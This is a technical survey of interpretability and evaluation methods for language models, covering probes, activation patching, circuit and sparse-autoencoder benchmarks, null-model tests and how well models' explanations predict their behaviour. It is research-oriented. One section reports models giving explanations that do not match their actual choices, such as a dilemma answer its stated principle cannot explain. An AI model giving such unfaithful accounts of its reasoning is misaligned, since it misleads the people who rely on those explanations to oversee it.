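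A badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, though, because Gekhman and colleagues measured only the order of the answers' scores, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but they tried only three. A better prompt for judging answers might narrow the gap, so 40% is best treated as an upper estimate for these models and questions.

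Other studies use probes to predict whether a model's answer will be right, but some of the probes' success does not come from the model's own knowledge. In a writing task, Villuri and colleagues found that ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe did (0.947 against 0.818). In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model's success could be predicted from a different model's activations for the same question. They used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of similar size, with three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

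Over the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's in predicting its success. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe on either model could do well by detecting which questions were hard. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There, the model's own activations predicted its success better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but not in mathematics. Some of what a probe detects about factual recall seems specific to the model, but much less than its overall score suggests.

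### Choosing a measure for each claim

| Claim | Measure | Controls to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can state the fact | Several wordings, with several replies to each | Success from guessing; share of declined answers |
| The model avoids wrong guesses | A score with a penalty for wrong answers | Size of the penalty; accuracy and declined answers separately |
| The model stores a fact but can't recall it | Questions with and without the original passage | The same pass rule for both |
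| Activations contain the information | A probe tested on unseen facts | Selectivity where words repeat; a classifier that sees only the text; results for every prompt wording |
| The model uses the information | Deletion until new probes fail, then the task again | Accuracy of the last probe; loss from deleting as many random directions |
| The model knows more than it expresses | A probe's ranking of answers against the best external score | Several external scores; correct answers to other questions as wrong candidates; a probe on another model |

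Evaluators can save work by starting with the cheapest measure and going further only when its result leaves a question open. The homework company could test 200 facts about units and dates as follows:

1. Ask about each fact in four wordings and take eight replies to each, or 6,400 replies in all. If the model gets nearly everything right, stop, because the company only needs the model to state these facts.
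2. For the facts it fails, let the model reason before answering, and try questions that supply some context. If this works, the fix is a better prompt.
3. If the remaining failures matter and token probabilities are available, compare the model's scores for right and wrong answers. Fit any cut-off on facts outside the test.
4. Train a probe only if the weights are open and the external scores still look too low. This takes more than 200 facts, since *Inside-Out* used 2,000 training questions and did nearly as well with 1,000.
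5. Say that the model uses a fact only after a deletion test in which a newly trained probe also fails.

A model that passes the first step may still not use the fact in Rosa's problem. The company can check this without access to activations by replacing "a fortnight" with "14 days" and seeing whether the model's answer changes from 60 to 84.

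## Measuring how well internal analyses explain a model

Replacing "a fortnight" with "14 days" changes the model's input. Researchers with access to a model's activations can make a similar replacement inside the model, one component at a time, to see which components the answer depends on. This produces a claim about how the model does a task, and a suite that reports such a claim needs a way to score it.

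### Swapping activations in one sentence

One much-studied test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to ___". The right completion is "Mary", and even small models usually choose it. To find the components responsible, researchers write a counterfactual input that replaces the second "John" with "Bob", so that neither "Mary" nor "John" is the better answer.

Activation patching combines the two sentences:

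1. Run the model on the sentence with Bob and save every component's activation.
2. Run it on the original sentence, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls.

Researchers usually measure a model's preference for one word over another in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If "Mary" normally scores 3.0 above "John" but only 1.2 above after researchers patch one attention head, that head accounts for 1.8 of the difference. Patching gives a component a value that the model produces for some input, whereas setting the component to zero may not.

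A circuit is a set of components and connections that may carry out the task. To test one, researchers leave it unchanged and replace the activations in the rest of the model with those from the sentence with Bob. If the model still prefers "Mary" about as strongly, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.

A single activation usually mixes several kinds of information, and a sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of features $h$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

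$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_D$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

so the network pays for poor reconstruction and also for active features. If $x = (3, 3)$, two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) could rebuild it with strengths of 3 each, at a cost of 6λ. One feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of 4.24 and costs only 4.24λ, so training favours it. In the sentence about the apple, a researcher might hope to find a feature for "this name has appeared before" and patch that feature alone.

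Many researchers choose which features to delete or strengthen by finding those whose activations rise and fall with the behaviour, but changing these features may have little effect on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this, while deleting the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but they also ran a wider test on four pairs of models and autoencoders. In that test, gradients correctly predicted whether deleting a feature would raise or lower the answer's score in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe read only the last token and so predicted no change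 for any feature inactive there, which probably explains many of its misses. Evaluators who plan to change features should therefore rank them by the effect of changing them.

### A common test for rival methods

Researchers have invented many methods for finding circuits and features, and have often tested each on their own data with their own metric. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, April 2025), provides a common test with two tracks. One scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding where a model stores a particular quantity.

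Both tracks use four tasks:

- completing sentences like the one about Mary and John
- adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, where the prompt states the colour
- answering school science questions from a benchmark called ARC, which has an easy and a hard set

The second track adds the RAVEL dataset, about the country, continent and language of cities. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The published results leave out some combinations of model and task, because a circuit for a task means little if the model can't do the task. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the name sentences right but only 6% of the colour questions.

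Each item comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which matters because the counterfactual partly determines what the circuit explains. A counterfactual with Bob leads to a circuit for choosing between the two names already in the sentence, while one that replaced Mary with a random name would lead to a circuit for preferring "Mary" to, say, "Max". Two teams that chose their own counterfactuals could therefore find different but equally correct circuits in the same model.

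Researchers develop their methods on public training and validation items and can check them on a public test set. For the official leaderboard, they upload their circuits or features, and the benchmark's team scores them on a private set. The private name sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones, so a circuit that works only for familiar names would score badly. The private sets range from 50 items for the colour questions to 1,000 for the name task.

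### Scoring a circuit

Let $m$ be the difference between the two answers' logits. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, meaning that researchers have patched everything. If the whole model prefers "Mary" by 3.0, the empty circuit by 0.2 and the circuit by 2.3, faithfulness is 2.1/2.8, or 0.75.

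A "circuit" that contains the entire model is perfectly faithful and explains nothing, so size has to count too. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. With $k$ as the share of connections in the circuit $C_k$, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

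$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Suppose a method's circuits have faithfulness 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1 at sizes 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The area consists of three strips.

| Size of circuit | Width | Average faithfulness | Added to CPR | Added to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
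| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.805 | 0.195 |

Here the two scores add up to 1, so either one determines the other. This no longer holds when faithfulness rises above 1. Some components make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them can favor "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. If the four faithfulness values were 0, 1, 1.6 and 1, CPR would rise to 1.22, which counts as better, but CMD would rise to 0.32, which counts as worse.

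CPR is suited to finding the components that help a model get the right answer, and CMD to explaining how the model does the task, including the components that hurt its performance.

### Which methods found the best circuits

Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for every connection, and large models have billions of connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change between the two sentences by the output's gradient with respect to that activation. If an activation changes by 2 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.8. A refinement averages the gradient over several steps between the two sentences, as integrated gradients does for input words.

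The next table averages results over 11 task-model combinations. The CPR figures come from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025). The CMD figures are averages of the scores that Mueller and colleagues published.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.27 | 0.72 |
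| Information flow routes, which compares vectors without patching | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over activations | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |

Averaging gradients over inputs gave the best result on both scores. It beat plain attribution patching by a large margin on CPR but a negligible one on CMD, and plain patching had a better CMD on Llama's hard science questions, 0.18 against 0.22. A method that learns which connections to remove did about as well on the name task, with a CMD of 0.03 on both models tested, but it needs too much memory for the larger models.

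Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to use a circuit they had specified. They scored each method by AUROC, this time for telling real connections from false ones. Averaging gradients over activations did best, with 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores. They suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples because it is so slow, and that changing one connection at a time can give misleading results.

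Edin and colleagues show that suppressing positions one at a time can make important ones look unimportant. Suppose an attention head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If researchers suppress either of the first two positions, the head shifts that position's weight to the other and the output is still 1. If they suppress both, only the third position is left and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined.

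Their own method, GIM, alters the gradients to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together. On MIB's public test set, it raised the average CPR to 2.13, but its CMD was about as good as that of the averaged-gradient methods. For Gemma on the name sentences, its CPR was 3.54, so averaged over all sizes, its circuits gave the right name an advantage about three and a half times as large as Gemma does. GIM is evidently good at finding the components that help, but its circuits match the model's behaviour no better than the older methods' circuits do.

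### Finding where a model stores a quantity

MIB's other track starts from a guess about the steps a model takes. For 17 + 25, the guess might be that the model stores a 1 to carry, because 7 + 5 is more than 9. A method has to identify the part of an activation that holds this carry. Evaluators then copy that part from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, into the run on 17 + 25. If the method has found the carry and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

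A method can copy the whole activation, some of its individual numbers (which Mueller and colleagues call neurons), some features of a sparse autoencoder, or directions that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns for this purpose. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Quantity | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
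| Position of the right option, colour questions | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Position of the right option, easy science questions | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Chosen answer, easy science questions | 88% | 85% | 74% | 68% |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |
| A city's continent | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |

DAS scores highest throughout, as expected, because it is the only method that learns its directions from the hypothesis under test. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, and here they did worse, which is surprising because autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and are meant to provide better units than neurons. Mueller and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders, though, so the result may not hold for better ones. The scores for the carry may be low because the models don't use one, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's two parallel paths for 36 + 59 would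 suggest, or because they store it in a form that none of these methods can pick out.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the circuits Llama 3.1 8B uses to complete "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", along with three harder versions of the task. They measured faithfulness, which is how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survives when researchers keep only the circuit, and completeness, which is how much survives when they remove it and keep the rest. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to both scores, and neuron circuits were as small and as faithful as circuits of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they took neurons from the output of the model's feed-forward blocks. Taking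 them from inside the blocks made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The study used only 40 test pairs per version and a simple point of grammar, so harder tasks might still favour autoencoders.

### Eight scores for a sparse autoencoder

Researchers who want to use autoencoders have to choose among many designs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, March 2025) offers a standard set of eight metrics for comparing them.

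| Metric | What evaluators do | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction | The model predicts the next token almost as well as before |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature, then predict which texts activate it | The predictions are right |
| Sparse probing | Train a probe on only one, two or five features | The probe detects a named concept |
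| Feature absorption | Look for gaps in a feature such as "starts with S" | The feature is active for nearly all such words |
| RAVEL | Copy features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" | The model puts Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French |
| Unlearning | Suppress features linked to hazardous biology | The model loses that knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a probe that confuses profession with gender, then delete the gender features | The probe gets better at profession |
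| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the features for one class, such as one profession | Only the probe for that class gets worse |

Loss recovered has the same form as circuit faithfulness. If a model's prediction loss is normally 2.0 but rises to 2.4 with the reconstruction and to 10 when researchers set the activation to zero, the score is (2.4 − 10)/(2.0 − 10), or 0.95. In absorption, a feature for words that start with S may be active for 95% of them and inactive for the rest, because more specific features are active for those words instead. Anyone who relied on the feature's label would be wrong about the other 5%.

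Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations slightly less well but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. With most other designs, larger autoencoders reconstructed activations better but separated concepts less well. A developer who looked only at reconstruction would have missed both results. Karvonen and colleagues also warn against combining the metrics into one score, because the metrics differ in scale and noise and any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

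### Auditing the scores

A year later, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, SAEBench co-designer Chanin (2026) used three tests to check whether six of the benchmark's evaluations could be trusted.

To measure noise, Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed. With TPP set to delete 50 features, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 23% of that. Two autoencoders scored once each would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as the average score itself, before anyone could be confident that the gap was real. Most of the other evaluations varied much less, some by only 0.2%.

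A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to calculate how many of the true features each one had found. Sparse probing scores tracked this quality fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the autoencoders had room to learn. TPP scores at the standard setting had a correlation of about zero. A perfect autoencoder, made from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When SCR deleted 500 features, its correlation with quality was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. The automated interpretability and RAVEL scores could not be tested this way because they need real text or a real model.

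Chanin's remaining test tracked autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B during training. Scores for SCR and TPP with 500 deleted features fell as training went on, even though training should improve the autoencoders. Chanin then compared four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed in one setting, training each from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 metrics, counting each metric's settings separately, reliably distinguished the four, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several others, a different autoencoder scored best for each of the three starts. A developer who compared similar designs after training each one once would mostly be choosing at random.

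A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes each probe by cross-validation, was the most reliable metric in the audit. Its results varied by only 0.2% across repeated runs with five features. It distinguished the most dissimilar autoencoders throughout training and was among the seven metrics that could distinguish similar ones, though the differences it found there were small. The extra datasets probably helped by reducing the effect of any one dataset's quirks, just as more prompt wordings helped Noël's probes.

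Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, two of the five metrics on which the Matryoshka design led in SAEBench. This weakens some of SAEBench's conclusions. The Matryoshka design still leads on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, but Chanin didn't audit absorption, and the tests during training used only one language model.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that research on language models has the same problem in a worse form. It collects studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, word attributions and circuit searches all produced plausible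 explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on null models, which keep a network's structure but lack the mechanism in question. Evaluators can randomise all the weights or only one block, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained version of the model. Each choice answers a different question. Keeping the word embeddings and randomising the rest, for instance, shows how much information was already in the input. If $T$ is the analysis's score and evaluators build $B$ null models, the p-value is

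$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models with } T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{observed}}}{B + 1}$$

If the real model scores higher than all 20 null models, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. Several of these nulls take at most one extra pass through the model, so they often add little computation.

The paper applies this test to familiar results. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test found no detectable difference between BERT and 100 randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it found a difference only in the middle layers. The other layers can still contain the information, because even random layers pass on much of what is in the words themselves, and a probe can read it there. The trained model's contribution is the gap between its score and the random copies' scores, which a comparison with guessing greatly overestimates.

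The faithfulness ratio is unreliable for circuits in a random, untrained network. Such a network has almost no preference between "Mary" and "John", so the ratio's denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take nearly any value. Comparing the effects in logits would be safer. MIB's random circuits are a different control. They show that a method picks better connections than chance within a trained model, but not what it would find in an untrained one.

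Several explanations may fit a model equally well, and null models don't solve this problem. In the paper's smallest example, a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two components $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only $A$, only $B$, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. Evaluators can distinguish the circuits by setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0. The real network then outputs 1, as does the circuit with both components, while the circuit with only $B$ outputs 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and self-repair suggests that backup components like these are common.

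The paper recommends that researchers report a range of explanations instead of a single one. To do this, they would repeat the analysis with other random seeds, other datasets and resampled items, then report the spread of results and every circuit that fits about equally well. The paper also recommends stating how much of the behaviour the best explanation does not account for.

The paper argues that many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are already statistical checks. This is its answer to anyone who thinks better methods will be enough without a new statistical framework. Researchers who want to recover the one algorithm they believe a network runs may be right that it exists, but they still need evidence that rules out the alternatives, as the network with two copies shows. Those who only need an explanation to be useful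 still need a control, because a test of usefulness can give a good result by luck. The paper exempts exploratory work, where researchers are looking for ideas to test later.

The argument is persuasive as a rule for reporting results, but less persuasive as a judgment of the field. MIB includes a model whose circuit is known, and some methods recover much of that circuit. However, the model is small and performs only one task, so high scores on it don't guarantee high scores on Llama.

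### What a suite can put in its results

These scores depend on the task and the method as well as the model, so none of them measures how interpretable a model is. With gradients averaged over inputs, Llama 3.1 8B has a CMD of 0.00 on arithmetic and 0.22 on the hard science questions. The method can also change which model scores better. On the colour questions, Gemma scores better than Qwen by 0.06 to 0.08 with gradients averaged over inputs, but Qwen scores better by 0.05 to 0.07 with gradients averaged over activations.

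Details that have little to do with a model's reasoning can also affect the results. DAS located the carry in 54% of swaps for Llama and 31% for Gemma, which was no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues think the likely reason is that Llama's tokenizer keeps a number such as 42 as one token, while Gemma's splits it into digits. The test also leaves out items the model gets wrong, so it can't explain the failures that evaluators often care about most.

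A suite can report how well a specific method explained a specific model's behaviour on a specific task. For the homework company, which has access to the weights of models A and B, an entry might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and items | Model A, 500 additions of two numbers below 100 |
| Method | Attribution patching, gradients averaged over inputs |
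| Counterfactual input | The same question with two other numbers |
| Result | CMD 0.08; 0.06 to 0.11 when evaluators resample the items |
| Control | Random circuits, CMD 0.73 |
| Other explanations | Two further circuits of similar size fit about as well |

If the same analysis gives model B a CMD of 0.15, with a range that doesn't overlap A's, the company can report that this method explained B's additions less well than A's. It shouldn't call B the less interpretable model, because another method might explain B better than A, and neither figure covers word problems like Rosa's.

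## Testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour

Circuit and feature scores require access to a model's internals. Evaluators who see only the model's answers can still test an explanation, because the explanation implies something about how the model would answer other questions. Suppose a model answers 60 to the problem about Rosa's coins and explains that it counted a fortnight as ten days. Anyone who believes the explanation would expect a different answer if the problem said "14 days", but the same answer if Rosa spent a different number of coins.

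Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answer to a changed input after reading the model's explanation. The observer is more often another language model than a person. A good score shows that the explanation helps the observer predict the model's behaviour, but not that it describes the model's computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds numbers describes carrying the 1. This would let an observer predict its answers to simple sums, although researchers saw the model use two parallel paths instead.

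### Accuracy with and without the explanation

An observer can often predict the second answer without any explanation, by knowing the subject or assuming that the answer will stay the same. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the improvement that the explanation brings:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer sees the question, the answer and a similar second question, and predicts the model's answer to the second.
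3. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
4. The model answers the second question, and evaluators check both predictions.

If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79 with the explanation, it has improved by 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. If accuracy falls to 0.64, the gain is −0.20, which means the explanation made predictions less accurate.

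Dividing by the room for improvement affects comparisons between models. Explanations from Qwen 3 4B and Claude Opus 4.5 both raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, but observers predicted Claude more accurately without explanations, so its normalized gain was 28% and Qwen's was 24%. The division also magnifies noise when $A_0$ is high. When $A_0$ is 0.98, one more correct prediction in a hundred adds 50 percentage points to the normalized gain.

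A gain of 1 (100%) may be out of reach, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers to calculate the best possible gain, which would go to an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. It was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were only 36% and 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

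### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five language models as observers. They used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six datasets are tables of records, and the team turned each record into a short description with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars.

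For the six tables, the second question came from another record in the same table that differed in at most two features. Using an existing record avoids impossible cases. An older method, which changes one feature at a time, produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. The second question also needs to be close to the first, because the answer to a distant one can depend on information the explanation doesn't give. If a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because they weigh 2 grams and 1 gram, an observer can't predict how it would compare a pea with a dollar bill without knowing what weight the model would give for the bill.

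Explanations helped observers predict the behaviour of all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain, which is the share of observers' errors that explanations removed, ranged from 11% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models had higher gains, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

Some explanations also failed in ways the averages don't show. The mean gain was 43% on the diabetes records but only 6% on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of −30%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and women, it swerved, again choosing the option that killed the men, which the stated principle can't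 explain.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The definition doesn't require the observers to have predicted correctly before reading the explanation, so some of the answers may have been hard to predict anyway. Evaluators could check this by counting how often all five observers are wrong without the explanation.

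### Explanations borrowed from another model

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model's behaviour, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gains, averaged over the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
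|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better than the borrowed ones in every family, and none of the 95% intervals for the difference included zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider lacks. But the borrowed explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so observers mostly learned how a competent model might reason about such a case.

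The remaining difference could arise without introspection. A model that generally gives weight to how long people have held a job will tend to use that feature and to mention it, without inspecting how it reached a particular answer. Some models could also draw on their written reasoning, though the Gemma models had none and still showed a small advantage.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found much the same pattern in reading comprehension. They used pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passage and asked GPT-5-mini to predict each model's exact answer. Llama 3 8B's written reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting other models' answers.

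### Beyond yes-or-no questions about tables

Tables of records suit this test unusually well. Each question has only two possible answers and lists every feature that could change, so an explanation can name the ones that mattered. A bug in a program or an odd turn in a story comes with no such list. When Mayne and colleagues tried BBQ, a test of social bias, the gain was only 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The subject matter may partly explain these low gains, since gains were also low on the car dilemmas.

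The best kind of explanation also varies with the task. In the reading test, Hong and Roth found that reasoning written before the answer raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points, but an explanation written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4. Naming the sentence that an attribution method ranked highest raised it by 10 to 17 points, while naming the highest-ranked token barely raised it. On the tables, explanations written for the user helped more than Qwen's reasoning, which was on average five times as long.

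How much an explanation helps also depends on the observer's ability. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and changed each question in several ways. Explanations raised a weaker observer's accuracy by about 0.30 and a stronger one's by about 0.15. They also helped human participants. On questions with added context, the weaker observer's accuracy without an explanation was 0.405, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. This is probably because observers could decline to guess, so some of the gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer.

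In the study by Mayne and colleagues, observers made the opposite error and expected too many changes. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. Telling them to expect the same answer might have corrected part of this bias too.

### Tracing the cause of an odd answer

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, extended the test to open-ended conversations. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behaviour and then searches for its cause:

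1. It collects 30 replies from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real users.
2. A second language model reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour.
3. An investigating model edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies and measures how often the behaviour now appears. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments.
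4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and weak investigations drop out.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Removing the surrounding program made little difference. The original names, which suggest a maximum and a minimum, evidently caused the error.

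The investigator's explanation may be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues test observers on narrower claims instead of treating it as the truth. Each claim states that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour appears by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they exclude claims in between.

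With 30 replies to each version, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 13 points. A measured change of 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could explain a change of 15. Using such clear labels means that the test provides little information about moderate causes, such as a phrase that makes an error 30 points more common. The false claims are still hard to spot, because the investigator thought each one worth testing. An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in model fees.

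### Tools that describe activations in words

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read activations. One is the sparse autoencoder, with a written label for each feature, and the other two produce ordinary sentences.

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained further to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert activations from the model under study into the oracle's prompt and ask, for instance, which word the model is hiding. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues to a secret word without saying it. A standard oracle named the word from the activations behind a clue 93% of the time.

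They then trained new oracles on activations from the fine-tuned models, expecting them to become specialists. In the clearest case, averaged over several kinds of prompt, the standard oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets. A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracle. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

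A natural language autoencoder consists of two altered copies of the model under study. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how Anthropic's version works. The first copy turns an activation $h$ into a few short descriptive phrases. The second sees only those phrases and tries to rebuild the activation as $\hat{h}$. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, which researchers measure by the fraction of variance explained:

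$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. Three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, a description saying that the model believes it is being tested might work well for an activation that only records the formatting of benchmark questions. Anthropic's researchers tested some descriptions by intervening on the model. They changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations, and found that the line ended in "mouse" about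 half the time. This supports a causal link in the cases they checked, but a good reconstruction score can't replace such checks for other descriptions.

### No improvement over the transcript

In CHIVE's main test, the observer read a conversation with Gemma 3 27B and estimated the probability that a claim was true. It could also call one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the AUROC over 1,294 claims, where 0.5 is chance.

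| Observer | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
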